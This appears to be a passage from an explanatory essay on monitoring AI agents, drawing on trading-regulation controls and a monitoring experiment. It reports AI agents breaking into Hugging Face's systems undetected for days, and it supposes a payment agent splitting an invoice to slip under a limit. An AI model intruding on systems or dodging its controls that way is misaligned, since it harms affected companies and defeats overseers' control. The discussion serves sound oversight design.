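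Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, on every market. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". It can't reverse completed trades, so it wouldn't have removed the positions Knight had built up. Firms therefore also need a way to shut down the program without disrupting the market, because a firm that trades heavily may cause harm if it stops abruptly.

When a firm lets clients trade through its connection to the market, every order must pass through the firm's controls. These must be separate from the client's controls, and only the firm may change the limits. A company could treat its payment agent like such a client. The agent can have its own checks, but the limits that protect the company should be kept where the agent can't edit them.

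A limit is also of little use if the trader can get round it. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes hard blocks, which traders can't override, from soft blocks, which warn them when an order comes close to a limit. Firms must have hard blocks, while soft blocks are only strongly recommended. Traders shouldn't be able to get round a hard block by splitting a large order into smaller ones. A payment agent could similarly split a €6,000 invoice into three payments, perhaps because it has learned that large payments fail. The hourly limit would allow this, so the monitor would need another rule that adds up payments to the same supplier.

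In its non-binding briefing, ESMA advises firms to consider testing again after changes such as retraining a learned component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a significant change.

Trading shows that fixed limits are practical even for very fast programs, but it provides less evidence of how much harm they prevent. After a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that practices differed and weren't always robust.

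### When there are too many records to read

A separate record helps only if a person or a program checks it in time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the two companies first communicated about the intrusion on or around 20 July, and OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own technology on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

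Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, which summarises the Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI's staff found evidence of the hack in internal logs on 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had published its account. Staff sometimes struggled to monitor the large amounts of data from the company's many tests. OpenAI told Reuters that the investigation contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

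One response is to let fixed rules decide which findings a person should see. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested this on an AI system that checks financial documents for auditors. They created a set of documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, for each of 120 fictional manufacturing companies. For 100 of the companies, they made a second set with one deliberate error, such as a wrong total. The system processed each set once, which gave 220 runs.

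Eight monitors then examined the data the system had logged about its own work. None used a learned model. Some applied fixed rules, and others flagged measurements unusually far from the average, typically by more than two standard deviations. The monitors produced 10,453 findings. Fixed rules sent 243 of these, or 2.3%, to people and left the rest to automatic tracking.

That is a large reduction, but most of the 243 findings were of no use. One monitor produced 220 of them, one per run, because the test software counted hidden files as documents and expected 20 documents instead of 10. Without these, only 23 findings remain. The rules also selected findings by severity, which depended largely on which monitor had raised them, so the 2.3% mainly reflects how the researchers had labelled their monitors in advance.

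The monitors also failed to detect the deliberate errors, because a more basic fault made runs with an error look the same as runs without one. The system treated every document as an invoice, even bank statements and shipping papers. One monitor reported the consequences of this fault about 46 times per run and accounted for 96% of all findings.

Boston and colleagues conclude that in a new system, monitoring first reveals faults in how the parts fit together, and that engineers have to repair these before monitors can detect individual mistakes. The experiment supports this conclusion for one system with faults the researchers already knew about. It doesn't show that the discarded 98% contained nothing important.

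These monitors relied on the system's own logs, so they had no separate sensing. They also checked each run after it had finished, so they couldn't have blocked anything. In real use, a monitor could compare the system's conclusions with records from the companies' banks, as in the payment example.

### Errors that break no rule

Some failures of language models leave no trace in any outside record. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat, when the real limit is 30. The message is polite, short and on time. No money moves and no database changes. The first outside sign may come six weeks later, when the shop refuses the return.

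A simple monitor can catch this error if the shop anticipates it. Whenever a message contains the word "return" and a number of days, the monitor could compare the number with the shop's policy and block the message if they differ. But it would miss a message that says "two months" or assures the customer that there's no hurry. Each new rule covers a few more phrasings, and some rules will block correct messages, such as one about a supplier with a different return period.

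Rules work better when a claim has a definite form and can be compared with something. A program can check whether a quotation appears word for word in the cited document, whether the numbers in a table add up, or whether new code passes its tests. All three checks can miss errors. A model can quote a sentence accurately and draw the wrong conclusion from it, and code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing in an untested case. Many of SWE-agent's failures were just as hard to notice, because it submitted a wrong repair in the normal way.

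Poor judgement is even harder to check. If an agent recommends the more expensive of two suppliers, every fact in its report may be correct. Whether the choice was bad may depend on events over the next year, and even then people may disagree.

### What learned monitors add

A learned monitor can judge the meaning of a text, which fixed rules can't. The shop could ask a second language model to compare each of the chatbot's messages with the written policy. That model could recognise that "there's no hurry" is misleading, even without a rule about the phrase. Boston and colleagues cite research in which language models acting as judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. However, the judges tended to favour longer answers, and the order of the answers affected their verdicts. Agreement with human preferences also doesn't measure how well the judges detect false answers.

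The shop gives up several kinds of independence in return. The two models may have learned from much of the same text and so share misconceptions, just as programs from different coding tools often failed on the same inputs. The monitor also reads what the chatbot wrote, so a confident but false explanation could mislead it. The Littlewood–Rushby bound doesn't help, because nobody can claim that a learned monitor is perfect.

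Giving the learned monitor different data can restore part of this independence. If the payment agent and its monitor both read only the fake invoice, the same convincing letterhead may fool both. The monitor has a better chance of catching the fraud if it sees evidence that didn't come from the fraudster, such as the purchase orders, the delivery records and the date the supplier's bank details last changed. This helps even if the monitor uses the same language model as the agent, although its judgement still isn't independent.

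False alarms limit what such a monitor should do by itself. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments, of which 10 are for fake invoices. A learned monitor that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine invoices would raise about 58 alarms, and only 8 would be correct. Cancelling all 58 payments would annoy many suppliers. Holding them for an hour while an accountant checks them would be much less disruptive, and the accountant would read 58 invoices instead of 1,000.

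The learned monitor should be able to hold a payment, but not to raise a limit or release a payment the bank has blocked. Then, if it misses a fake invoice, the company can lose no more than the fixed limits allow. To find out how much the monitor adds, the company has to test it on mistakes the agent really made, because fake invoices that engineers invent for the test may be easier to spot than the ones that fooled the agent.
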